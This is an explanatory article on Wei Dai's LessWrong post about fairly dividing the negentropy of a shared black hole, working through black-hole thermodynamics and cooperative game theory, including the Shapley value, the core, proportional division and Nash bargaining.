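# Wei Dai's "Fair Division of Black-Hole Negentropy" and cooperative game theory

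## The post and the physics of black holes as entropy dumps

"Fair Division of Black-Hole Negentropy: an Introduction to Cooperative Game Theory" is a post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and the long-term future. LessWrong's *Fairness* index page dates it to 16 July 2009 and gives a reading time of two minutes. Dai told readers that he had barely heard of cooperative game theory until a few weeks earlier, and he offered one example to help them decide whether to learn more.

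In the example, the members of a far-future civilization each own some matter. They gain the most if all of it eventually goes into a single black hole, and they have to agree on how to divide the gain. Dai mentions "other proposed solutions" but works out only one, the Shapley value, which gives each member an average of what they add to the groups they could join. He takes most of the game theory and nearly all of the physics for granted.

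### Cooperative games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known problem in game theory, two prisoners decide separately whether to betray each other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. They can't avoid this because neither can hold the other to a promise. Non-cooperative game theory studies situations like this, where players choose their own moves and nothing enforces an agreement. Cooperative game theory assumes that players can make binding agreements, and studies which ones they will reach and how they will share the proceeds. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes the two approaches as counterparts within one discipline.

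A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a rule, the characteristic function $v$, that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every group $S$ of players. It does not describe the players' moves. Game theorists call each group a coalition, and the group of all players the grand coalition. The number $v(S)$ is what the coalition can obtain by itself. Three players can form seven coalitions, so seven numbers describe the whole game. A known weakness of this format is that it cannot represent cases where a coalition's results depend on what outsiders do, as when two companies compete for the same customers. The black-hole example mostly avoids this problem, because the capacity of one group's black hole does not depend on what other people do with their own matter.

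Dai's example also needs transferable utility, the assumption that players can pass value to one another one for one, like money. Here, members transfer the right to discard bits of entropy. Dai suggested in a LessWrong comment that enforcement of the agreement could come from law, from code that provably fixes how the agents decide, or from physics, as with the black hole. Nobody can take matter back out of the hole, so nobody can withdraw a contribution. But physics doesn't stop the other members from shutting a contributor out afterwards, so the promise of a share needs some other guarantee.

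### Why a black hole

Entropy measures how much information about a system's exact microscopic state is missing when only its large-scale properties are known. In bits, it is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to determine that state. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never decreases, so anyone who lowers entropy in one place must raise it by at least as much elsewhere.

Erasing computer memory is the standard example. Erasure resets a memory cell that could hold a 0 or a 1 to 0, so one bit of entropy leaves the cell and has to go elsewhere. If it goes into surroundings at temperature $T$, the erasure takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum is called Landauer's limit. Reversible computing can avoid most erasures, but, as Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, even a very advanced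 civilization has to erase bits when it corrects errors or makes fresh memory.

Negentropy is the maximum entropy a system could hold minus the entropy it already holds. A box of gas has some negentropy if one end is hotter than the other, and none if the temperature is the same throughout. Dai assumes that negentropy will be the main constraint on an advanced civilization. Energy is conserved, so what people call using it up is really the loss of negentropy.

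A black hole has an enormous amount of room. Stephen Hawking's theory gives a hole of mass $M$ the temperature

$$T = \frac{\hbar c^3}{8\pi G M k},$$

which for the mass of the Sun comes to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin. Because the mass stands in the denominator, heavier holes are colder. Heat that enters a body raises its entropy by the amount of heat divided by the temperature, so a cold body takes in more entropy per joule than a warm one. Most bodies warm up as they absorb heat and become worse dumps. A black hole gets colder and becomes a better one. Adding a small mass $dM$ adds energy $c^2\,dM$, so the entropy rises by

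$$dS = \frac{c^2\,dM}{T} = \frac{8\pi G k}{\hbar c}\,M\,dM,$$

and adding this up from nothing to $M$ gives

$$S = \frac{4\pi G k}{\hbar c}\,M^2.$$

In everyday units, this is about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits per kilogram squared. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ bits. The Sun has roughly 10⁵⁸ bits, so nearly all of the black hole's entropy counts as negentropy.

Dai writes the maximum, in bits, as the square of the total mass. This is correct if the unit of mass is about 5 micrograms. Changing the unit multiplies every coalition's value by the same constant, so the shares don't change.

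Cooperation is worthwhile because a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. Suppose one member owns 3 units of mass and another owns 2. Separate holes would give them room for 9 and 4 bits, or 13 in all, while a single hole would give them room for 25. A hundred members with equal masses would get a hundred times as much from one hole as from a hundred small ones. If entropy grew only in proportion to mass, pooling would create no surplus to divide.

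These figures are upper limits on the entropy that the civilization can produce over its whole history, given by the entropy of a black hole made from all the matter. Nobody in the example wants to feed a black hole for its own sake.

### The refrigerator argument of 1997

More than a decade before the post, on 14 December 1997, Dai sent a message titled *the ultimate refrigerator* to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in the far future of technology. Dai (1997) argued that advanced civilizations will need cooling because computers and radio receivers work better cold. A large radiator in deep space can bring equipment down to the 3 kelvin of the cosmic background radiation, where erasing a bit takes 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules. To go much lower, he thought, one needs a black hole. He put the temperature of a solar-mass hole at about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, roughly a sixth of the standard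 value, and the energy needed to erase a bit there at about 10⁻³¹ joules. A civilization could build an insulating shell around the hole, or just orbit it with its radiators pointing inwards. If he was right, advanced civilizations should live near black holes and be almost invisible.

Anders Sandberg, who later wrote about the same question, liked the idea. Replying under the same subject line, Sandberg (1997) added that the hole's limited area would restrict how much entropy it could take per second.

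The economist Robin Hanson thought the analysis was confused. In *Re: the ultimate refrigerator*, Hanson (1997) objected that erasing a bit produces one bit of entropy at any temperature, and that negentropy is the resource that matters. He still agreed that advanced civilizations would want black holes, but his reason was that a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, while in more familiar uses of matter entropy grows only in proportion to mass. The 2009 post later used the same quadratic premise.

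Dai did not concede at once, and a few days later Hanson (1997) tried a different argument in a second message on *the ultimate refrigerator*. If erasing bits in the cold really saved something, one could erase bits at a low temperature, let them become random again at a high temperature, collect the difference in energy and repeat the cycle for ever. That would be a perpetual motion machine. (A real version of the cycle is just a heat engine, and it stops when the two temperatures have evened out.) Dai (1998) accepted the point in the same thread on 6 January 1998. He then asked whether any ordinary arrangement of matter, in a reasonable volume, could have a maximum entropy proportional to the square of its mass, since it could serve as a memory that one never had to erase. By 2009 he was calling the black hole the only known system whose entropy grows that way.

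### Slow heat and lossy mergers

Hanson also raised the practical problem that very little radiation flows at such low temperatures, so extracting the negentropy would be slow. Dai (1997) calculated the rate in a reply on 16 December. A complete shell at 1 kelvin around a black hole of one solar mass would send 6.2 watts into it and get rid of 6.5 × 10²³ bits per second. A shell at 0.1 kelvin around a black hole with the mass of the Milky Way would send in 6.2 × 10²⁰ watts and get rid of 6.5 × 10⁴⁴ bits per second.

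At six watts, the hole would need some 10³⁹ years to take in a second solar mass. The process is also wasteful, because the hole is some sixteen million times colder than the 1-kelvin shell. The hole gains about sixteen million bits of entropy for every bit the shell discards, and the difference is unused negentropy. To come close to the full $M^2$, the civilization would have to keep the surface facing the hole barely warmer than the hole itself, which would almost stop the flow of heat.

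So people with a deadline don't reach the ceiling, but pooling still helps them. At a fixed shell temperature, the number of bits per second is proportional to the hole's area, which also grows with the square of its mass. A hole twice as heavy therefore takes in entropy four times as fast.

Members also lose mass if they first build their own holes and merge them later, because merging black holes give off gravitational waves, which carry mass away. *GW250114* (Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues, 2025) tests Hawking's area law using the clearest such signal up to then, which the LIGO detectors recorded on 14 January 2025. Under this law, the total surface area of black-hole horizons cannot shrink. Since a hole's entropy is proportional to its area, this is the black-hole version of the second law of thermodynamics. The team estimated the masses and spins of the original holes from the early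 part of the signal, and those of the final hole from the vibrations after the merger, leaving out the loudest part in between. The final area was larger than the two original areas combined, at a significance of 4.4 standard deviations. Similar tests on the first gravitational-wave detection, from 2015, had reached about 2 standard deviations.

The two holes, of 33.6 and 32.2 solar masses, produced one of 62.7, so about 3 solar masses went into waves. The final hole also spins quickly, which reduces its area for a given mass. If the original holes are treated as not spinning, the standard area formula gives an increase in total area of about 57%. A merger that lost no mass and left no spin would have doubled the area, so the actual increase was a little over half of the surplus that the post's formula predicts.

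The area law also limits how much a merger can lose. Abac and colleagues note that two holes that do not spin can lose at most about 29% of their mass as waves. At that limit, the merged hole has the same area as the two originals combined. In the game, this means a merger can waste the whole surplus but cannot leave the partners with less capacity than they had apart. A civilization that feeds its matter into one hole from the start avoids the collision. The observation supports the area law, but the step from area to entropy still rests on theory, since nobody has detected Hawking radiation from a real black hole.

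### Colder places and later times

In the comments under the post, Dai cautioned that some kinds of universe may offer better entropy dumps than black holes. If the universe were open and had no dark energy, the background temperature would fall towards zero, and negentropy would be practically unlimited. He had made a similar point in 1997, writing that patient civilizations in an open universe might do better to hoard their matter until everything got colder.

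Sandberg and colleagues later suggested that we see no aliens because advanced civilizations have gathered their resources and are waiting for the universe to cool. They called this the "aestivation hypothesis", after the word for sleeping through the hot season. Because of dark energy, the background temperature levels off after about 1.4 trillion years, at around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, given by Landauer's limit, is then about 10³⁰ times lower than today.

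If that is right, the black hole is not the best dump for anyone who can wait. The energy in one solar mass, released as heat at that final temperature, would allow about 10¹⁰⁰ erasures, against 10⁷⁷ for the black hole. But the number of erasures would grow only in proportion to mass, so the owners in Dai's example would have no reason to pool. Waiting that long is hardly practical, because Sandberg and colleagues calculate that each erasure would bring a pause of 100 quadrillion years. They consider about 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects, rather than heat, cause most memory errors. Against a background at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, any black hole heavier than about a dozen Suns is the better dump, and the quadratic advantage of pooling returns.

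Two decades after the mailing-list thread, Hanson returned to the subject with two physicists. Their paper, *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel 2019), argues that waiting has no benefit until the very distant future. It shows that the aestivation argument works if a civilization's stores can supply energy but cannot absorb entropy, so that all waste must go into the background radiation. But real matter can absorb entropy, because an engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasures and push the waste entropy into the colder body, without using the background. One bit of negentropy erases one bit, whether it is used now or later. Waiting begins to help only once the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to one temperature. This supports Hanson's 1997 point with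 a worked model, and the thermodynamics seems right. It removes the reason to sit idle today, but leaves the very cold background as a second resource for later.

Dai and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, discussed how the two resources fit together in a LessWrong thread about Dyson spheres, structures that would enclose a star to collect its light. Dai suggested that civilizations should turn stellar matter into energy with small black holes, which radiate strongly, and dump the waste heat into large ones. Tallinn asked whether aestivation wouldn't easily beat that. Dai pointed to the reply by Bennett and colleagues and concluded from it that a civilization could dump heat into a large hole now, then reverse the process once the background had become colder than the hole. It would then use the hole's radiation as its power source and the background as its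 dump. He thought the total amount of computation should be the same, but much of it could happen earlier.

Another participant doubted that anyone could collect the energy released as a large black hole evaporates. Evaporation would take something like 10¹⁰⁰ years, and no structure around the hole would survive that long on so little power. Dai suggested using medium-sized holes instead. That may work, since evaporation time grows with the cube of a hole's mass, but it would change the game in the post. If holes above a certain size are useless later on, owners who already have enough matter for one hole of that size have much less to gain from sharing a bigger one.

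## How the Shapley value divides the negentropy

Dai's calculation starts with two owners, Alice with mass $A$ and Bob with mass $B$, who join the common project one after the other. If Alice joins first, she adds $A^2$ to the project's value. Bob then raises the value to $(A+B)^2$, so his marginal contribution, the amount he adds by joining, is $(A+B)^2 - A^2 = B^2 + 2AB$. If Bob joins first, he adds $B^2$, and Alice then adds $A^2 + 2AB$. The Shapley value gives each owner the average of their two marginal contributions, which is $A^2 + AB$ for Alice and $B^2 + AB$ for Bob.

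With masses of 3 and 2, the numbers are:

| Order of joining | Alice adds | Bob adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, then Bob | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Bob, then Alice | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Average | 15 | 10 | 25 |

Pooling creates 12 more bits of negentropy than two separate holes would. The Shapley value credits all 12 to whoever joins second, then averages over the two possible orders, so each owner gets 6 of them. These orders are used only in the calculation, so nobody's share depends on when their matter actually reaches the hole.

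### More than two owners

For $n$ players the rule is the same, with an average over all $n!$ orders of joining. Twenty owners can join in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. As the mathematician Anil Venkatesh explains in *The Shapley Value, or How to Split a Bill*, one can group the orders and get by with roughly $n \cdot 2^n$ steps, which for twenty owners is about 21 million. The post states the answer for $n$ owners and leaves out the working, but the black-hole game has a shortcut. Multiplying out the square of the total mass gives

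$$(m_1 + \dots + m_n)^2 = \sum_i m_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} 2m_im_j.$$

Owner $i$ always adds $m_i^2$, whatever the order. The term $2m_im_j$ appears at the moment when the later of $i$ and $j$ joins. Each of them is the later one in exactly half of all orders, so each gets half of the term on average. Owner $i$ therefore receives

$$m_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} m_i m_j = m_i\,(m_1 + \dots + m_n),$$

their own mass times the total mass. If Eve joins Alice and Bob with a mass of 1, the hole has room for 36 bits, of which Alice gets 18, Bob 12 and Eve 6. Alice and Bob both do better than before, because each of them shares a cross term with the newcomer.

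Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, proved the same result for any game whose value comes from pairs of players. They give the example of cities dividing the income from the highways between them. The Shapley value gives each city half the income from every highway that ends there. In the black-hole game, the $2m_im_j$ that two owners produce together corresponds to the income from a highway, and each owner also produces $m_i^2$ alone.

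### What the axioms prove

One commenter complained that the post presented the procedure as more or less arbitrary and should give some rationale for it. Dai, who had mentioned "symmetry" and "additivity" without explaining them, referred the commenter to Wikipedia and a textbook by the economist Hervé Moulin.

The missing rationale is a theorem that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. In the now usual version, which Venkatesh gives, it has four axioms:

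- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the grand coalition. In the black-hole game, the owners divide all the bits and waste none.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same share. Owners of equal masses are an example.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing. An owner without any matter is in this position.
- Additivity: if the same players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

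According to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Shapley's own list had only three axioms, with the null-player condition included in efficiency.

The theorem proves that exactly one rule satisfies all the axioms. To see why, take a simple game that produces a fixed amount if all members of some group are present and nothing otherwise. People outside the group are null players and get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency force an equal split among them. Every cooperative game is a sum of such simple games, with positive or negative amounts, so additivity determines the division in every game. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) calls each amount the dividend of its group, meaning the surplus that the group creates beyond the surpluses of its smaller subgroups. For Alice and Bob, the dividends are 9 for Alice alone,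 4 for Bob alone and 12 for the pair. Groups of three or more add no dividend in the black-hole game because a square contains no terms with three different masses, which is why splitting the cross terms equally gave the right answer.

So anyone who rejects the Shapley value has to reject one of the axioms. None of the axioms covers whether some group of owners would do better by leaving, which has to be tested separately.

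Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, promoted the post at once for what he called its "obvious extreme importance". His comment mostly concerned an imagined corporation that forms out of many internal projects, with no management at the top to decide who gets what. He thought that without a unique way to divide the value, the corporation might break up because every member considers themselves the "critical final ingredient" and wants to be paid accordingly. Alice and Bob face the same difficulty. If each claims what they add by joining last, they claim 21 and 16 bits, or 37 in all, but only 25 are available. A hundred owners with one unit of mass each would claim 19,900 bits when only 10,000 are available. Averaging each member's contribution over all the orders of joining makes the shares add up to the available total.

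Corporations are a harder case than black holes. Venkatesh discusses a standard example in which a business owner and $n$ workers can earn nothing without each other. The Shapley value gives the owner half the profit and each worker $1/(2n)$ of it. He warns that the calculation treats everyone in the game as equally irreplaceable, which people in a real market often aren't. One could add the possible replacements as players, but would then have to estimate the value of many more coalitions.

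### The doubt about additivity

One participant in the thread found symmetry and the null-player axiom perfectly reasonable, but not additivity. The doubt is understandable, because the other axioms concern a single game, while additivity ties the shares in one game to the shares in others that the players may never face.

In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), H. Peyton Young replaced the additivity and null-player axioms with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that a player's share not fall if a change in the game leaves their marginal contribution to every coalition the same or larger. The Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies it together with efficiency and symmetry. In place of strong monotonicity, the proof uses only the weaker condition that a player's share depends solely on their own marginal contributions.

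Suppose Bob also owns a cold gas cloud that can take up 10 bits whether or not it is part of the common project. The cloud doesn't change Alice's marginal contributions, so under Young's condition she gets none of the 10 bits. A rule that divided the new total by mass would give her 6 of them. Most people would probably agree with Young, but a defender of division by mass can reply that the cloud should have stayed out of the pool.

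Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, kept additivity but reduced the number of games it has to cover. The axioms still single out the Shapley value when they are applied only to the games that smaller groups of the same players could play among themselves, and to sums and differences of those games. Someone dividing a black hole's negentropy therefore has to defend additivity only within this smaller family, which is a much weaker requirement than defending it for every conceivable game.

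### Why the shares match the masses

Several readers thought the game theory unnecessary. Since black holes are "not picky eaters", as one of them put it, they suggested treating the hole as a public company and issuing shares in proportion to the mass each owner puts in. This proportional division gives Alice and Bob three fifths and two fifths of 25, or 15 and 10, the same as the Shapley value. The two methods also agree for $n$ owners, since the Shapley value $m_i(m_1+\dots+m_n)$ is the fraction $m_i/(m_1+\dots+m_n)$ of the square of the total mass.

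Another commenter, who had arrived at proportional division by intuition, asked whether the Shapley value would still match it if negentropy depended on mass in some other way. It would not if, for example, value grew with the cube of mass, although no known entropy dump works like this. Alice and Bob together would then have $5^3 = 125$ bits. If Alice joins first, she adds 27 bits and Bob adds the remaining 98. If Bob joins first, he adds 8 and Alice adds 117. The averages are 72 for Alice and 53 for Bob, while proportional division gives them 75 and 50.

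With two players, the Shapley value gives each player what they could get alone plus half the surplus. The surplus in the cubic game is $125 - 27 - 8 = 90$, so each gets 45 of it. Proportional division would give Alice 48 of the surplus and Bob 42. Bob, the smaller owner, therefore gets more under the Shapley value, by $\tfrac{1}{2}AB(A-B)$ bits.

The thread then worked out exactly when the two rules agree. Let $u(x)$ be the value of a hole of mass $x$, with $u(0)=0$. Setting Alice's Shapley share equal to her proportional share gives

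$$\frac{u(A) + u(A+B) - u(B)}{2} = \frac{A}{A+B}\,u(A+B),$$

which simplifies to

$$\frac{u(A) - u(B)}{u(A+B)} = \frac{A-B}{A+B}.$$

The commenter who found this equation could not see what it meant and asked for help. Another participant multiplied it out, differentiated with respect to $B$ and set $B = 0$. The result is the differential equation

$$u'(x) = \frac{2u(x)}{x} - u'(0),$$

whose solutions are $u(x) = c_1x + c_2x^2$. For two owners, the rules agree at all masses only if value has this form. It is also sufficient for any number of owners. When value is simply proportional to mass, every owner always adds the same amount per unit, so both rules give shares in proportion to mass. The squared part does the same by the calculation above, and additivity lets us combine the two. Dai, the participant concluded, "just got lucky with that example".

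The argument needs $u$ to be differentiable, but an older theorem removes even that condition. Rearranged, the equation reads

$$\frac{u(A) - u(B)}{A-B} = \frac{u(A+B)}{A+B}.$$

The left side is the slope of the line between two points on the graph of $u$, and the right side depends only on the sum $A+B$. Aczel (1985) showed in *Mathematics Magazine* that only polynomials of degree two or less have slopes that depend on this sum alone. The formula means that the average gain per unit of mass between Bob's holding and Alice's must equal the average value per unit of mass in the whole pool, which is a fair answer to the commenter who asked for its meaning.

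The same coincidence occurs outside black holes. Suppose several buyers place a joint order, and the price per unit falls linearly as the order grows. Their total bill is then the sum of a linear and a quadratic term in the order's size, so charging everyone the same unit price gives exactly the Shapley value.

### Which division is fairer?

The Shapley value and proportional division agree for black holes, but the thread went on to ask which is fairer when they differ. One participant found in Moulin's book a property called "equal impact", which the Shapley value has and proportional division lacks. It requires that Alice lose as much if Bob leaves as Bob would lose if Alice left. In the cubic game, the Shapley value has each of them lose 45 bits if the other leaves, while under proportional division Alice would lose 48 and Bob 42.

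Roger Myerson studied this property in 1980 as "balanced contributions" in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*. In his model, players meet in "conferences", groups that can sign binding agreements, and a rule is fair if every conference benefits all its members equally. He proved that each game has exactly one fair rule, which is also the only rule with balanced contributions. When players can pass value to one another and any group may meet, the fair rule gives the Shapley value. Myerson's definition of a rule already requires that connected players waste nothing, so equal impact determines the Shapley value only when combined with efficiency.

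In the cubic game, balanced contributions requires Alice's share minus 27 to equal Bob's share minus 8. Since the shares must add up to 125, Alice gets 72 and Bob gets 53. With a third owner, one first solves each pair in this way and then uses the results to solve for all three. Myerson also interpreted the property in terms of bargaining. A player may threaten to withdraw from every conference, and under balanced contributions the threats between any two players are equally strong. His principle requires comparing one person's gain with another's, which he conceded is a real assumption. The comparison is easy with bits of negentropy, at least if a bit is worth the same to everyone.

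Another argument for the Shapley value is that it applies to any cooperative game. Proportional division requires knowing how much each player "contributed", which a game's characteristic function doesn't include. A commenter pointed out that even in the black-hole game it is unclear what to measure. The shares could be proportional to mass or to the negentropy that each owner could have had alone. Using negentropy divides the 25 bits in the ratio 9 to 4, giving Alice about 17.3 and Bob 7.7.

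One participant believed that nobody could extend proportional division coherently to all games, because the axioms would turn it back into the Shapley value. This is true only if one insists on all of those axioms. *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (2025) studies a rule that divides the total in proportion to what each player could obtain alone. The paper derives this rule from three axioms: efficiency, a condition on the ratio of shares when only two players matter, and a consistency condition that the Shapley value does not satisfy. In the black-hole game, however, the rule gives a 9-to-4 split, not the split by mass that the readers had in mind.

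### Moving mass between owners

The best argument for dividing by mass is that nobody can profit by shifting matter around beforehand. In the cubic game, with a mass of 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob, the Shapley value gives Alice 17 of the 27 bits and Bob 10. If Alice gives half her matter to Eve, who had none, before the division, each of the three owns one unit and by symmetry gets 9 bits. Alice and Eve then have 18 between them, and Bob has lost one bit although nothing about his matter or the hole has changed. Alice herself is worse off unless Eve passes at least 8 bits back to her, which a binding agreement could guarantee. Under proportional division, Bob gets 9 bits whether or not Alice transfers the matter.

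Alice can split her matter further, among $k$ equal holders, which lowers Bob's share to $8 + 2/k$ bits, so he never loses more than 2 bits. With other value functions, two small owners facing Bob may want to merge instead. If value grew with mass to the power 1.5, for example, Alice would get 3.51 as a single owner, while she and Eve would get only 3.46 between them.

A commenter sketched a proof that only proportional division stops players from gaining by shifting mass among themselves. If the others can do this without changing their combined share, Bob's share can depend only on his own mass, the total mass and the number of players. If a player with no mass also gets nothing, two holdings must together earn as much as one holding of their combined size. Half the mass must therefore earn half the share, and likewise for other fractions, so shares must be proportional to mass.

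The requirement becomes far too strong if it covers every way a group could rearrange the values of its coalitions, not just movements of mass. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) proves that, with three or more players, only equal division satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a strong ban on such manipulation. Under these conditions, a player's share can depend only on what they could get alone, what everyone else could get together, and the total. For any game, there is another with the same three numbers for that player in which all players are interchangeable. Symmetry gives the player an equal share there, so they must get an equal share in the original game too. Alice, Bob and Eve, with masses of 3, 2 and 1, would each receive 12 of the 36 bits, and even an owner with no matter would get an equal share. Proportional division avoids this result because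 moving mass usually cannot make all the owners interchangeable without changing Bob's own mass.

The commenter who sketched the proof for proportional division didn't find the result very satisfying, and suggested treating the situation with free transfers as one game within a larger class, then applying a general concept such as the Shapley value. Nobody in the thread built that model, but part of the answer follows from symmetry. If Alice and Bob can both split their holdings freely and end up with pieces of equal size, every piece gets the same share. The Shapley value then gives Alice's pieces 18 bits in total and Bob's 9, the same as dividing by mass. This is a good practical argument for dividing by mass where matter is interchangeable and its ownership is easy to hide. It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's corporation, whose members contribute different things and have no common unit to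 split.

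## What the core and Nash bargaining say about the same division

Dai's post does not discuss the core or Nash bargaining, the best-known alternatives to the Shapley value. The comparisons below apply both ideas to the post's game.

### Divisions that no coalition would leave

The core is the set of divisions in which every coalition receives at least what it could obtain alone. If Alice has a mass of 3 and Bob a mass of 2, she must get at least 9 bits and he must get at least 4. Pooling yields 25 bits, so Alice can get anything from 9, where Bob takes the whole surplus from pooling, to 21, where she does. The Shapley value gives Alice 15, the midpoint of that range.

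A third owner adds conditions, because pairs can leave too. If Eve joins with a mass of 1, there are 36 bits to divide. Alice and Bob must get at least 25 between them, Alice and Eve 16, and Bob and Eve 9. An equal split of 12 bits each fails, since Alice and Bob would have 24 and could get 25 without Eve. Under the Shapley value, the same pairs get 30, 24 and 18 bits, so nobody gains by leaving.

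This holds for any number of owners. Let $M$ be the total mass and $m(T)$ the mass of a coalition $T$. Under the Shapley value, each owner gets their own mass times $M$, so the members of $T$ together get $m(T)\,M$. If they left, they would get $m(T)^2$. Since $M \ge m(T)$, they can't gain by leaving.

The core also limits how much a coalition $T$ can get, because everyone else must receive at least $(M-m(T))^2$. So $T$ gets between $m(T)^2$ and $M^2-(M-m(T))^2$, and the midpoint of that range is $m(T)\,M$, its Shapley share. *Fairness consideration in cooperative games* (Černý, 2021) describes two other rules, the nucleolus and the τ-value. The nucleolus maximizes the smallest margin by which any coalition's share exceeds what it could get on its own, then the next smallest, and so on. The τ-value is a compromise between the most and the least that each player can reasonably claim. The nucleolus,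 the τ-value and the Shapley value differ from one another in many games, but all three give the midpoint in the black-hole game.

### Convex games

The black-hole game is convex, which means a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition they join grows. An owner with mass $m_i$ who joins a coalition of mass $m$ adds $m_i^2 + 2m_i m$ bits, which rises with $m$.

Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that the core of a convex game has an especially regular structure, with the Shapley value at the centre of gravity of its corners. The theorem appeared in a journal in 1971. Oyama (2023), in *Cores of Convex Games*, gives a short proof that the Shapley value is in the core. Suppose the players join in some order and each receives the value they add. Take any group of players $T$. By convexity, each member of $T$ adds at least as much to everyone who has already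 joined as they would add to the earlier members of $T$ alone. The members of $T$ therefore receive at least $v(T)$ in total. This holds for every group, so every order produces a division in the core, and so does the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value.

Proportional division passes the same test whenever value is a convex function $u$ of mass with $u(0) = 0$. The value per unit of mass, $u(x)/x$, then never falls as $x$ grows. Proportional division gives every coalition the whole pool's value per unit of mass, $u(M)/M$, which is at least what the coalition could get per unit alone. In the cubic game, for example, Alice's share in the core can be anything from 27 to 117 bits. That range includes both her Shapley share of 72 and her proportional share of 75, so the core can't settle the thread's dispute about which is fairer.

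The core does rule out some of the alternatives, such as dividing the bits in proportion to what each owner could have had alone, which gave Alice and Bob a ratio of 9 to 4. Suppose one owner has a mass of 10 and ten others have a mass of 1 each. Alone, the large owner could have 100 bits and each small owner 1, so this rule gives the large owner about 364 of the 400 bits. The ten small owners share the remaining 36, but they could have 100 if they made their own black hole together.

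If the value function isn't convex, the core can include proportional division but exclude the Shapley value. For example, an entropy dump might take one bit per unit of mass but not work below 2 units. Alice has 2 units, and Bob and Eve have 1 each. Alice can get 2 bits alone, and Bob and Eve can get 2 together. The Shapley value gives Alice 2⅓ bits, which leaves Bob and Eve with only 1⅔ between them, so they would leave. Proportional division gives Alice 2 bits and Bob and Eve 1 each, and this is the only division in the core.

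### Nash's bargaining solution

The core describes which agreements are stable, and usually there are many of them. John Nash wanted a single answer for two people who can gain by cooperating. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, measures each person's gains in utility, a number that represents their preferences, including preferences between gambles. He sets the utility of no cooperation at zero. The unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so the answer must not depend on it. He then assumes three things about the agreement:

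- No other available agreement is better for both people.
- If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- If some options disappear but the agreement they would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.

The only rule that satisfies these conditions is to maximize the product of the two gains. In the proof, Nash rescales the utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available point can then have gains totaling more than 2, because some gamble between that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the options therefore fit inside a large symmetric square with (1, 1) on its edge. If everything in the square were available, the first two conditions would select (1, 1). By the third condition, removing the extra options doesn't change the choice.

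When people can pay each other in a common currency that they value linearly, Nash's rule splits the surplus from cooperation equally. Suppose Alice and Bob will each keep a private black hole if talks fail, which gives them fallbacks of 9 and 4 bits. Each then gets 6 of the 12 bits of surplus, for totals of 15 and 10 bits again. For two players with transferable utility, the Nash solution always equals the Shapley value.

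The third condition is the hardest to accept. If a law forbade agreements that give Alice more than 16 bits, Nash's solution would still give her 15 and Bob 10, although she could no longer threaten to hold out for 20. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule that makes each person's gain proportional to the most that person could gain. With the 16-bit limit, it would give Alice about 13.4 bits and Bob 11.6.

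### Why three owners are different

Now let Alice and Bob own 10 units each and Eve 1. One shared hole has room for 441 bits, while three private holes have room for 100, 100 and 1, so the surplus from merging is 240 bits. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the three gains, which gives each owner a third of the surplus, or 80 bits. Alice and Bob therefore get 180 bits each and Eve gets 81.

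Nash bargaining gives Alice and Bob 360 bits between them, but they would leave because they could get 400 from a black hole without Eve. Eve gets 81 bits, almost twice the 41 that her matter adds to what the pair can get alone. The Shapley value gives Alice and Bob 210 bits each and Eve 21, so all three are better off with Eve in the pool.

The many-player Nash solution goes wrong because it uses only what each owner can get alone and what all of them can get together, which leaves out the 400 bits that Alice and Bob could get as a pair. It also gives owners more if they split their matter among several names. If Eve put half her matter in the name of a fourth owner, the two shares would total about 121 bits.

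Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, try to repair this. They add a new axiom to adapted versions of Nash's and prove that the solution should still maximize the product of gains over individual fallbacks, but only among divisions that no coalition can improve on. A coalition's threat has no effect until it becomes binding. In this example it does, and the solution moves just far enough to keep Alice and Bob from leaving:

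| Rule | Alice | Bob | Eve | Alice and Bob together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, individual fallbacks only | 180 | 180 | 81 | 360 |
| Nash, limited by what coalitions can get | 200 | 200 | 41 | 400 |
| Shapley value | 210 | 210 | 21 | 420 |

With the repair, Eve gets all the negentropy that her matter adds, so Alice and Bob gain nothing by letting her in. The division is in the core, but on its boundary.

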